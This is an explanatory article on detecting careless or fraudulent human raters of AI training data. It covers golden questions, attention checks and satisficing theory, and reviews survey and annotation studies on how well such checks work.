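# Attention checks, satisficing and golden questions: detecting careless human raters of AI training data

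## Paid raters, their labels and the problem of careless work

Attention checks and golden questions are test items that researchers and companies plant in surveys or batches of paid work to find out whether the person answering is paying attention. Survey researchers have used such checks for decades because some respondents click through a questionnaire just to finish it. Companies that build AI systems have the same problem with their raters, the people they pay to label or compare material used to train or test a model. A rater who doesn't read the material still submits a full set of labels, and those labels look like anyone else's.

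### From a click to a trained model

Much of raters' work consists of preference comparisons, in which they see a prompt and two model responses and pick the better one. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave paid raters comparisons from a public safety dataset and asked them to choose the safer response. One prompt asks for a cheap and easy way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. Response 1 suggests using contractors licensed to obtain the species. Response 2 says that no efficient and legal way exists, and recommends protecting habitats and reducing demand. Anyone who reads both should pick Response 2.

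The click leaves a small record behind, consisting of the prompt, the two responses and a single bit for the choice. Developers collect these records in very large numbers and use them to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which response people would prefer. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and turns the scores of two responses into a probability that people prefer the first:

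$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

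In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

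Both routes treat the click as correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, observe that developers often use human labels as a gold standard. Even developers who suspect mistakes often do nothing special about them, partly because mistakes are hard to find in so much data. If a rater in a hurry clicks Response 1 on the endangered-species item, training slightly raises the score of the advice about contractors and lowers the score of the refusal. One such click hardly matters, but many random clicks pull the two scores together, and the reward model loses some of the contrast that the raters were hired to supply.

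### Who the raters are and what they earn

AI developers often buy this work through intermediaries. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The workers' circumstances vary widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a report on the better-paid workers, lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent holders of advanced degrees who can't find other work.

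Pay varies just as much. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers write prompts for Anthropic's coding tool, compare the code from two models and choose the version they prefer. Two reported earning $280 per task, each taking about an hour. Snorkel AI, the data company running the project, has an approval process that sometimes involves back-and-forth with a contractor over a submission.

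*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. The survey is small and comes from organizations with a cause, but it includes workers who tend to be missing from job advertisements. The median of 3,262 rates advertised on AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour, though many of those rates were for specialist work.

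The form of payment matters at least as much as the amount. A rater on piece rates who does a task in half the time doubles their hourly wage, as long as nobody rejects the result. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but employers can restore it by setting a time for each task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers given such a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 percent said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Short time estimates and inadequate training probably cause some of what looks like carelessness to the buyer.

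A buyer can also add a bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues paid their raters a fixed base plus a bonus of half that amount, and told them beforehand that the bonus depended on answering the check correctly. Raters also face the threat of removal. The same paper quotes a rater on Reddit, who claimed to have made almost $2,000 on the platform Outlier, grumbling about people who cheat and then complain that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid".

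### Why the buyer cannot see effort

All of these schemes run into one obstacle. The company wants careful reading and receives a bit. Economists call this moral hazard: one party pays for effort, the other party chooses how much of it to supply, and the payer sees only a noisy result. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't assume that raters set out to cheat. Tiredness or a lack of expertise will also produce poor labels, and without any monitoring they expect raters to drift toward answers that save effort. (Why people do this, and in what different ways, is an old subject in survey research.)

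In many kinds of labelling, such as marking whether a photograph shows a cat, a second look shows whether the label is right. Preference comparisons often have no right answer, because two careful people can prefer different responses, so an unusual choice doesn't prove that the rater was careless. The company also can't judge a rater by the finished model. Developers pool each person's labels with those of other raters, and often with AI-generated labels, so nobody can trace a weakness in the model back to one person's careless work.

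A company can catch careless work by having an expert redo it. But Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company that can pay experts to inspect hundreds of items per rater could hire them to do the labelling instead, although their labels would then need checking too.

Requesters therefore plant items in the work, which is cheap and needs no second reader. An attention check is any item added to a survey or task to find out whether the person is reading. In one version of the endangered-species comparison, Liu, Cai and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling raters to "please select Response 2 to get the bonus", so anyone who noticed the line could pass without weighing the two responses.

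A golden question is a work item whose right answer the requester already knows. The requester mixes it in with the ordinary items to measure the rater. The same comparison becomes a golden question if the requester deletes the added line, shows the prompt and the two responses like any others, and records whether the rater picks Response 2.

### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

To judge how much a right answer on such an item shows about a rater's care, we need a model of how careless people answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues use about the simplest one. For each item, the rater judges carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. They call η the commitment level, and it ranges from 0, where every label is random, to 1, where the rater judges every item carefully.

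Take an item with two options and a certain answer, meaning that every careful person would choose the same one. The rater judges a share η of such items carefully and gets them all right. On the remaining share, 1 − η, the coin comes up right half the time. The chance of a right answer is therefore

$$\eta + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

If careful people disagree, and a share p of them favours one response, the rater picks that response with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. The table shows worked examples of both cases.

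| Commitment level η | Chance of the right answer when the answer is certain | Chance of the majority answer when 60% of careful people favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 58% |

The figures in the middle column make careless raters look more careful than they are. A rater who gets three out of four clear items right has ignored half of them, because half of the guesses were correct by chance. A rater who reads nothing still passes a single golden question half the time. The last column shows that on close calls, a rater who reads most items is nearly impossible to tell apart from one who reads none, which is why a requester would want clear-cut items for checks.

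The formula also measures how much contrast the reward model loses. Where every careful person agrees, labels from raters with η = 0.5 favour the better response only 75 percent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of about 1.1 points. At η = 0.8 the lead is 2.2 points, and with perfectly careful labels it would have no upper limit.

Careless raters don't always choose at random. Some always click the response on the left, for instance, though they score the same as random raters if the requester shuffles the sides. The assumption that η is the same for every item is harder to justify, and Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification.

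### What careless labels do to the model

The standard measurement of how much wrong labels harm training comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They first trained a large reward model and treated its judgements as correct. They had it label pairs of responses, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and used DPO to train a small language model on the result. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the same model's answer before this training.

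When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the version from before training more than half the time with 45 percent of the labels wrong, but at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse. Three different methods were used to corrupt the labels, and the choice of method made no significant difference.

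In the coin-flip model, the share of wrong labels on clear items is (1 − η)/2, so 45 percent noise corresponds to η = 0.1. On these figures, raters who read one item in ten would still have improved the language model slightly. This may help explain why careless work persists, since the model improves anyway and nobody sees how much better it could have been. The exact percentages are less reliable than the shape of the curve, because the language model had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the noise was simulated.

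Gao and colleagues also put the share of noisy pairs in real preference data at 20 to 40 percent, a range that later papers repeat. "Noisy" here means a disagreement with some reference judgement, such as an expert's, so the range includes honest differences of opinion and is not a rate of carelessness. If coin flips on clear items caused all of the noise, η would lie between 0.6 and 0.2, and raters would be ignoring 40 to 80 percent of their work. Most of the figures behind the range describe AI judges and reward models rather than people. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) cites the same range and names carelessness as one source of the noise, along with social bias and missing professional knowledge. It remains unclear how much of the noise comes from careless raters.

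Researchers have looked for training methods that tolerate bad labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, compares such methods by flipping up to 40 percent of the labels in two standard datasets and training a three-billion-parameter model on them. These methods work on labels the buyer has already paid for, while checks on raters come earlier, when the buyer can still withhold a bonus, send the work back or stop hiring the person.

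Whether golden questions help depends on the assumption that a rater has the same η on every item. If that holds, a long run of golden questions can be used to estimate η. A rater who gets 90 percent of them right has an η of about 0.8, and will also get about 90 percent of equally clear ordinary items right. But if a bonus depends on the golden questions and the rater learns to recognize them, the rater can earn it by reading those carefully and guessing at random on everything else. This produces a perfect record on the golden questions and worthless labels on the other items. The buyer sees that record but pays for the other labels, and so needs to know how well the record predicts their quality.

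## Satisficing and the other ways a rater can fail

A rater's record on golden questions predicts the rest of their work better for some kinds of failure than for others. The coin-flip model includes only one kind, in which the rater ignores an item instead of judging it carefully. Survey researchers have described many behaviours between these two, and some wrong answers have nothing to do with effort.

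### Krosnick's theory

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of why people give poor answers to survey questions. It builds on an account of how people give good ones, set out in Tourangeau and Rasinski's *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), which divides the work into four steps. A person interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, turns them into a judgement, and reports it by choosing an answer. A preference comparison involves much the same work. The rater figures out what the prompt asks and what the instructions mean by "safer", reads both responses while drawing on what they know about the subject, compares them, and clicks on their choice.

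Doing all four steps thoroughly takes effort, and many people lose interest long before the questions end. Some then settle for an answer that seems good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, borrowing the term from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes a weak and a strong form. In weak satisficing, people still take all four steps but think less about what the question means, search their memory less, and choose less precisely. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgement. They look for a cue in the wording that points to an answer they could defend, and if they find none, they pick arbitrarily.

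The theory names three causes: a difficult task, low ability and low motivation. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the 1991 version as a formula, in which the a's are weights:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

The causes in this ratio multiply, so a hard task does a lot of harm to a tired novice's answers but little to those of someone able and interested. The ratio can't be a literal probability, since nothing keeps it below 1. Difficulty includes distractions and a fast pace as well as hard wording. Ability includes practice in thinking about the topic, and motivation includes the belief that the answers will be useful. Buyers control some of these factors through the training they give and the time they allow.

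Krosnick predicted that people who satisfice will take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever a question asserts, endorse the status quo, give different things the same rating, say "don't know", or choose at random. Across ten studies that Krosnick reviewed, an average of 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, while only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. The order of a list of distinct options can also affect which one people choose. In every study where people read the options themselves and order made a difference, they chose the early ones more often. When interviewers read the options aloud, people usually chose the last ones more often, because they had heard them just before answering.

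The evidence on the causes is mixed. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles from 1987 to 2015. Among those that tested each cause, 74 percent found an effect of difficulty, 68 percent of motivation and 61 percent of ability. Only half of the articles that could have tested whether the causes combine reported that they did, so the multiplication in the formula has weaker support. Some behaviours also fit the theory better than others. For order effects, 22 articles had results in the predicted direction and 6 in the opposite direction, but for identical ratings the count was 15 to 12. Random answering, the only form of carelessness in the coin-flip model, featured in just two of the 141 articles.

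The role of motivation is especially unclear. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the idea, found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, but no more among people who cared little about the topic. Roberts and colleagues also complain that researchers who find no effect tend to conclude that nobody was satisficing, when the theory might be wrong. It is probably safest to use the theory as a list of shortcuts to look for, and to be more cautious about its account of who takes them.

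### Five raters and one wrong click

Consider the endangered-species comparison again, and suppose that five raters all click Response 1, which suggests using licensed contractors.

The satisficer reads Response 1, notices the word "licensed", decides it sounds responsible and never reads Response 2. The careless rater watches television and clicks the left-hand response on every item. The novice reads both responses closely but wrongly believes that a contractor's licence makes the harvest legal. The dissenter understands the law but thinks a flat refusal would send the person to a poacher, so suggesting the contractors is safer. The fraudster has opened several accounts and runs a script that always clicks left.

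Careless responding means answering without enough attention to the content, whatever the motive. It overlaps with satisficing, because someone who skips the judgement and picks at random isn't attending to the content either. But satisficing is a theory about saving effort, and careless responding is only a description of what the person does. The satisficer in this example did read something and did form a view. Fraud is different again, because it involves deceiving the buyer about who or what did the work. (Secretly passing the items to a chatbot would count.)

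The buyer can't tell from one click which of these happened, but a second observation sometimes makes it clear. The predictions below follow from the descriptions of the five raters, not from an experiment.

| Rater | If the buyer swaps the two responses | If the buyer offers a bonus for the right answer | If the buyer explains the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Picks the refusal, which now comes first | Probably reads both | Little change |
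| Careless rater | Picks the refusal, which is now on the left | Probably starts reading | Little change |
| Novice | Still picks the contractors | No change | Improves |
| Dissenter | Still picks the contractors | May give the expected answer without believing it | Little change |
| Fraudster | Picks the refusal, which is now on the left | No change without a better script | No change |

Swapping the sides shows whether a rater is responding to position or content, and the bonus shows whether they could do better. Real raters won't fall into such neat groups, though. Low ability is one of Krosnick's causes of satisficing, so a novice who finds every item baffling may well stop trying.

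### Does labelling behave like a survey?

Survey habits might not carry over to preference comparisons, which differ from opinion polls. The best-known test predates most current work on preference data. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 US raters in late 2022 whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts. Each layout used the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters labelling each tweet.

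| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

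The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters who ticked one box and moved on would produce this pattern, though the experiment didn't test why it happened. The single screen also needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. When raters went through the whole batch twice, they used each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest the raters may have been tired.

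The layouts also affected the trained models slightly. A classifier trained on the single-screen labels scored 77.2 percent on offensive language, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for classifiers trained on labels from the other layouts. These scores average accuracy on offensive tweets and accuracy on inoffensive ones. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout, which suggests that the layouts did not lead to very different standards for what counts as offensive.

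Kern and colleagues also report that in a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and others, raters marked 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. The order of items can matter too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but that person was paying close attention, so an order effect isn't in itself a sign of carelessness.

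A more recent experiment is closer to the work raters do now, which often involves checking AI output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Some raters only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

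Raters who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, as Krosnick's theory would predict if they were saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68 percent versus 66). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters had no meaningful effect.

The same experiment shows how easily a buyer could mistake a lack of knowledge for carelessness. Raters caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the labelling rules. One figure was technically correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting distinction, and only 21 percent of raters accepted it. Raters answering at random would have accepted it about half the time, and raters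 who accepted everything would always have been right, so most raters must have looked at the table and drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Which survey habits carry over

These experiments support some of the parallels between surveys and rating work. Others are still analogies.

| Survey habit | Possible form in rating work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding answers that lead to more questions | Overlooking faults when each one needs a correction | Experiment by Beck and colleagues |
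| Agreeing with a statement | Accepting a label that an AI suggests | Partial: in the same experiment, raters who liked AI let more of its errors through |
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing the left-hand response | Analogy with written survey questions |
| Looking for a cue to an easy answer | Choosing the longer response, or the one with more formatting | Analogy |
| Giving everything the same rating | Scoring every response 4 out of 5 | Analogy |
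| Saying "don't know" | Overusing a "tie" or "skip" button | Analogy |
| Choosing at random | Flipping a coin | Assumption of the coin-flip model |

A satisficing rater would probably favour the left-hand response, because raters read both responses on a screen. Speech may have the opposite effect. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* applies satisficing theory to survey questions with two options, and argues that people who hear the options will favour the last one. A rater comparing two audio clips might therefore lean towards the second.

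A preference for length or formatting is harder to interpret. A rater who always picks the longer response may be using length as a substitute for reading, or may value thorough answers. To tell which, the buyer would have to check whether the rater still picks the longer response when the extra text is padding.

Krosnick reports that people give better data when they rank things than when they rate each one separately, largely because some people take the shortcut of giving everything the same rating. A preference comparison is a ranking of two, so a rater can't take this shortcut unless the buyer provides a "tie" button.

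### Hard items, poor raters and bad moments

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to separate several of these causes statistically. They treat each label as a measurement of the right answer, plus some error. The error that rater i makes on item j on occasion t has three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here β is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who sees it. The term ρ covers the rater's stable tendencies, including poor knowledge, low conscientiousness and bias, and σ is a passing lapse, such as tiredness or distraction. For tasks where careful people can reasonably differ, Chew and colleagues add a term δ for a rater's own settled reading of an item, which they treat as part of what the rater is trying to express, not as an error.

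This puts the dissenter in δ, but both the novice and the habitually careless rater in ρ. The method can therefore identify a consistently unreliable rater, but not whether that rater lacks the skill or isn't trying.

Chew and colleagues tried the method on a dataset in which four raters judged 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the rater decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote an explanation. Two months later the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

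The results depended heavily on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus label, differences between items mattered most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for occasions. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error, or roughly a 35 percent chance against 6 percent for other items. That comparison is partly circular, because they used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

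Chew and colleagues then counted only the labels that a rater later rejected on reviewing their own work. With this count, the differences between items almost vanished (0.05) and the differences between raters became large (1.19). Raters mostly stood by their choices on ambiguous items, even where others disagreed. They conclude that much of the disagreement in this dataset comes from stable differences between people, not from items that confuse everybody. With only four raters, one unusual person could account for much of this result, and two rounds of labelling are very few for measuring lapses.

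However, *Consistency is Key* (2023) had people relabel items in four language tasks and found that they contradicted themselves as well as each other. Survey respondents are also only partly consistent. According to Krosnick, a person's tendency to agree with statements correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, but only about 0.35 after four years. Between two different sets of agree/disagree questions answered on the same occasion, the correlation averages 0.34. If raters' carelessness varies as much from one set of items to another, their scores on golden questions will only loosely predict the quality of their other labels, even when they have no idea which items are golden.

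### What a known answer can detect

A golden question can detect any failure that changes the answer. Several of them will usually expose careless raters and fraudsters' scripts, as long as the requester shuffles which response appears on each side. They detect a brief lapse only if one of them appears during it, and they won't detect a fraudster who copies good answers from an AI.

The novice will fail golden questions that need the missing knowledge, but the requester can't tell why from the score alone. If Beck and colleagues had used their technically correct figure as the answer to a golden question, 79 percent of their raters would have failed it, though many of them had presumably read the table. The dissenter also fails without being careless. If a confusing layout causes the mistakes, they will appear in many raters' records at once, and the requester should check the task for problems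 before suspecting the raters.

The satisficer may be the hardest to catch. Suppose a rater always takes the first response that seems acceptable, and the wrong response on each golden question is plainly terrible. The rater gets every golden question right, because they reject the terrible response if it comes first and never reach it if it comes second. On ordinary items where both responses are passable, the rater takes the first one, which is the better one only half the time. In the coin-flip model, the golden questions would give this rater a commitment level of 1, while the ordinary labels would be no better than those of a rater at 0. The rater has not recognized any of the golden questions and may not think of this as cheating.

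## Attention checks in surveys and how often they are wrong

A rater can get every golden question right without reading the second response, because the questions don't require it. Attention checks in surveys have the same weakness. Each one makes people read some part of the survey, and anyone who reads only that part will pass. Someone who reads everything can also give an answer that counts as a failure.

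### What each check makes people read

An instructed response item tells people which answer to give. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks people to select "Slightly disagree" from seven options so that the researchers can be sure their computers are working properly together. People can pass by reading one sentence. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) points out that they don't have to recall anything or form a judgement, which are two of the four steps in answering a real question. Someone who reads every statement but answers without thinking will still pass.

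An instructional manipulation check (IMC) hides the required answer in a longer instruction that contradicts the visible question. In an example shown by Lundmark and colleagues, a paragraph seems to ask which activities people do most often, followed by checkboxes for watching television, cooking and other activities. The end of the paragraph tells readers to tick only "Other" and write that they read the instructions. A person who skims the opening and ticks "Cooking food" fails. Some IMCs are much shorter. The polling company YouGov has used one that asks how interested people are in politics, but first tells them to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested".

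A bogus item is a statement that nearly every attentive person should answer the same way because the alternative is absurd. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, give the examples "I have never brushed my teeth" and "I work 14 months in a year". The item doesn't state the required answer, so people have to go through all four steps of answering, as they would with an ordinary statement. A bogus item therefore resembles the rest of the survey more closely than an instructed response item does, but people are also more likely to interpret it in unexpected ways.

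With repeated items, researchers ask for the same information twice, in the same words or opposite ones, and compare the answers. The research organization Faunalytics pairs "Do you usually make decisions quickly?" with "Do you generally take a long time to make a decision?" A person who strongly agrees with both probably didn't read one of them. Repeated items don't need a known right answer, so they are attractive for checking raters whose task is a matter of opinion.

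A comprehension question asks about a text the person has just seen. In one study by Lundmark and colleagues, people read about referral bonuses for a new email service and then had to say whether they or a friend sent the invitations in the story. Anyone who missed that detail could only guess. This design comes closest to testing whether people read the actual material, which is what the researcher cares about.

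Asking a question about the experimental text has a drawback when different groups read different texts. If one text is duller, more of its readers will fail the question, and a researcher who drops them will be comparing groups that no longer match. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, avoid this problem with mock vignettes. Before the experiment starts, everyone reads the same paragraph of about 140 words on an unexciting policy story, such as a new requirement for ships to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. They then answer up to three factual questions on separate screens, with five or six options each, and cannot go back to the text.

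Some designs are also easier than others to pass without reading. The figures below follow from the wording of the checks and assume a seven-point scale that ends in "strongly disagree" and comprehension questions with five shuffled options.

| Check | Passes by clicking at random | Passes by always clicking the last option |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed response item that names "slightly disagree" | 14% | Never |
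| IMC that requires two options at once | Almost never | Never |
| Bogus item, where any disagreement is right | 43% | Always |
| Same statement shown twice, where the answers must match | 14% | Always |
| Three comprehension questions, all of which must be right | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Someone who clicks "strongly disagree" on every item looks attentive on both the bogus item and the repeated one. Bowling and colleagues therefore recommend including some bogus items that people should agree with.

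### The first IMCs

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the IMC and first tested it on paper, in packets of unrelated questionnaires. Among 336 Stanford students considering a major or minor in psychology, 17.5 percent failed. Among 87 students and visiting high school pupils without that interest, 28.7 percent failed. A third group of 57 students also had no special interest in psychology but filled in the packet under supervision, and only 14 percent failed.

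The main experiment tested whether removing people who failed the IMC would make other results clearer. The 213 participants, at New York University, imagined lying on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch a soda, and stated the most they would pay for it. For half of them the soda came from a fancy resort, and for the rest it came from a run-down grocery store. The economist Richard Thaler had earlier found that people will pay more for the same drink from a resort. The two versions differed by only a few words, so a careless reader could easily miss the difference. Participants took the IMC afterwards, and 46 percent failed it.

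| | Resort | Grocery store | Variance of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the IMC (115 people) | $3.04 | $2.05 | 3.5 |
| Failed the IMC (98 people) | $2.43 | $3.05 | 26.4 |

Across all participants, the source of the soda had no detectable effect on the price people would pay. Those who passed the attention check were clearly willing to pay more at the resort.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. It rises with the number of people and falls with the noise in their answers. When Oppenheimer and colleagues dropped the people who failed the attention check, they lost almost half of their sample but also cut the variance to about a quarter of its original value. Going by those variances, the 115 people who passed gave about as precise an estimate of the price gap as an unscreened sample of 450 would have.

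The second task showed a smaller gain. People rated how likely they were to attend a football game in freezing weather, with a ticket they had either paid for or received free. The effect of having paid was 0.5 points on a nine-point scale for the whole sample and 0.8 points for those who passed, which still fell just short of statistical significance. Oppenheimer and colleagues could not show statistically in either task that people who passed responded differently from those who failed. The results fit the idea that those who failed hadn't read the scenarios, but one experiment of this size can't confirm it.

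People who failed the check also finished faster, in 153 seconds on average against 191 for those who passed, and they contradicted themselves more on a personality questionnaire. But both groups reported the same level of motivation, so asking people whether they are trying is probably not a good substitute for a check.

Perhaps the most useful result comes from a follow-up with 144 people, in which the IMC came first and anyone who failed had to try again. Fifty people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. Everyone then answered the soda question. Those who had initially failed offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, compared with $2.96 and $2.02 among those who had passed at once. Most of the people who failed could evidently do the task once something made them read.

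### A much larger test

Lundmark and colleagues, including Jon Krosnick, who proposed the theory of satisficing, had far more data. Their 66 online data collections from 2015 to 2019 covered 194,433 people. The studies tested newly discovered experimental effects, with an attention check after each experiment. Forty percent of people failed, and pass rates ranged from 34 to 87 percent across studies.

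Removing everyone who failed hardly changed the conclusions. The average experimental effect rose from 0.05 to 0.06. Of the 66 effects, 57 were statistically significant both before and after the removal, two gained significance and two lost it. The people who failed showed a weaker average effect of 0.02, but 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction among them alone, so many of them must have read at least some of the material.

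The results varied considerably with the type of check. For comprehension questions about the experiment, the effect was 0.08 larger among people who passed than among people who failed. The gap was 0.04 for instructed response items and zero for IMCs. Different studies used different checks, so differences between the experiments may account for part of this pattern. The zero gap is still a problem for the IMC, because Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced it to find people who weren't taking in the experiment. One possible explanation is that many people who read ordinary questions well enough fail a long trick question.

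Oppenheimer and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, warning that the less an IMC resembles the other questions, the less it can show about how people read them. For surveys made up of rating scales, they offered an alternative that told people to click a small blue circle and ignore the scale below it. About 7 percent of more than 1,000 students still clicked the scale, even though no question went with it.

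### Checks that catch different people

Shamon and Berning list published failure rates for attention checks from 3.5 to 46 percent in psychology, and as high as 78 percent in one political science study. Both the samples and the checks differ between studies, so we can't treat a failure rate as the share of careless people without knowing how good the check is.

In 2012, Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig compared several detection methods. Some used special items, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", and others used statistics that need no extra items, such as the longest run of identical answers. According to Curran's review *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (2016), the methods measured different things. Some correlated positively, some negatively and some not at all. Meade and Craig also asked people how diligent they had been, and the answers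 agreed reasonably well with some of the other methods, a more encouraging result than Oppenheimer and colleagues found.

Two methods for detecting careless respondents can be negatively correlated because people are careless in different ways. Someone who clicks "strongly disagree" 40 times in a row has a very long run of identical answers but never contradicts themselves on a repeated statement. Someone who clicks at random contradicts themselves constantly but has no long runs, so a method that catches one of these people will tend to miss the other.

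Even checks of the same design disagree. In 2014 Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances published a study that put four IMCs into one survey, in a random order for each person. One of them asked for the person's favourite colour but told them to select both red and green. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed 376 people from this study and give these pass rates:

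| Topic of the IMC | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| Favourite websites | 69% |
| Interest in politics | 73% |
| Favourite colour | 81% |
| Current feelings | 81% |

The correlations between pairs of checks ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. If the four checks had measured attention perfectly, and nobody's attention had changed during the survey, every correlation would have been 1 and the pass rates would have been equal. For the colour and feelings questions, this means that only about 55 percent of the people who failed one also failed the other. A researcher who had used just one of these questions would have removed a rather different set of people depending on which one they chose.

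Some of that disagreement arises because people drift in and out of attention over a long questionnaire. The rest is error, since inattentive people can pass by luck and attentive people can misread an instruction or click the wrong box.

Failing a check is still some evidence of carelessness. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* reports that people who fail such items are also more likely to give the same answer down a whole grid, rush, skip questions and contradict themselves. They do worse work as a group, but that is weak grounds for judging any one of them.

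### Attentive people who fail

Researchers usually assume that a wrong answer to a bogus item has no good explanation. Curran and Hauser (2019) tested this by having two groups of people talk aloud while answering such items. Some people occasionally gave valid reasons for the supposedly impossible answer. How often this happened varied a lot between items, and items developed specifically as checks tended to work better than improvised or borrowed ones.

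Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for the survey company CloudResearch, report two of these explanations. People who agreed with the leprechaun statement could say that they were paid every two weeks, just not by leprechauns. Others said they were interested in "parabanjology", an invented subject, because it sounded interesting and they didn't want to rule it out. These people had read the items closely enough to find interpretations the researcher had missed.

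Instructed response items avoid that problem because they leave nothing to interpret. But people can understand an instruction and decline to follow it. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, studied this in two web surveys. Most people passed the check, but 61 percent of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Most people understood why researchers use such checks, though a fair number found them controlling or annoying.

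The 61 percent may be too high because it depends partly on what people reported about their own compliance, and someone who has just missed an instruction may prefer to say they ignored it on purpose. But Silber and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the reason given for the check, and more people passed when the reason made sense to them. This fits the idea that some failures are refusals, although an explanation might also have made people more alert. Raters who could lose a bonus have much less reason to refuse.

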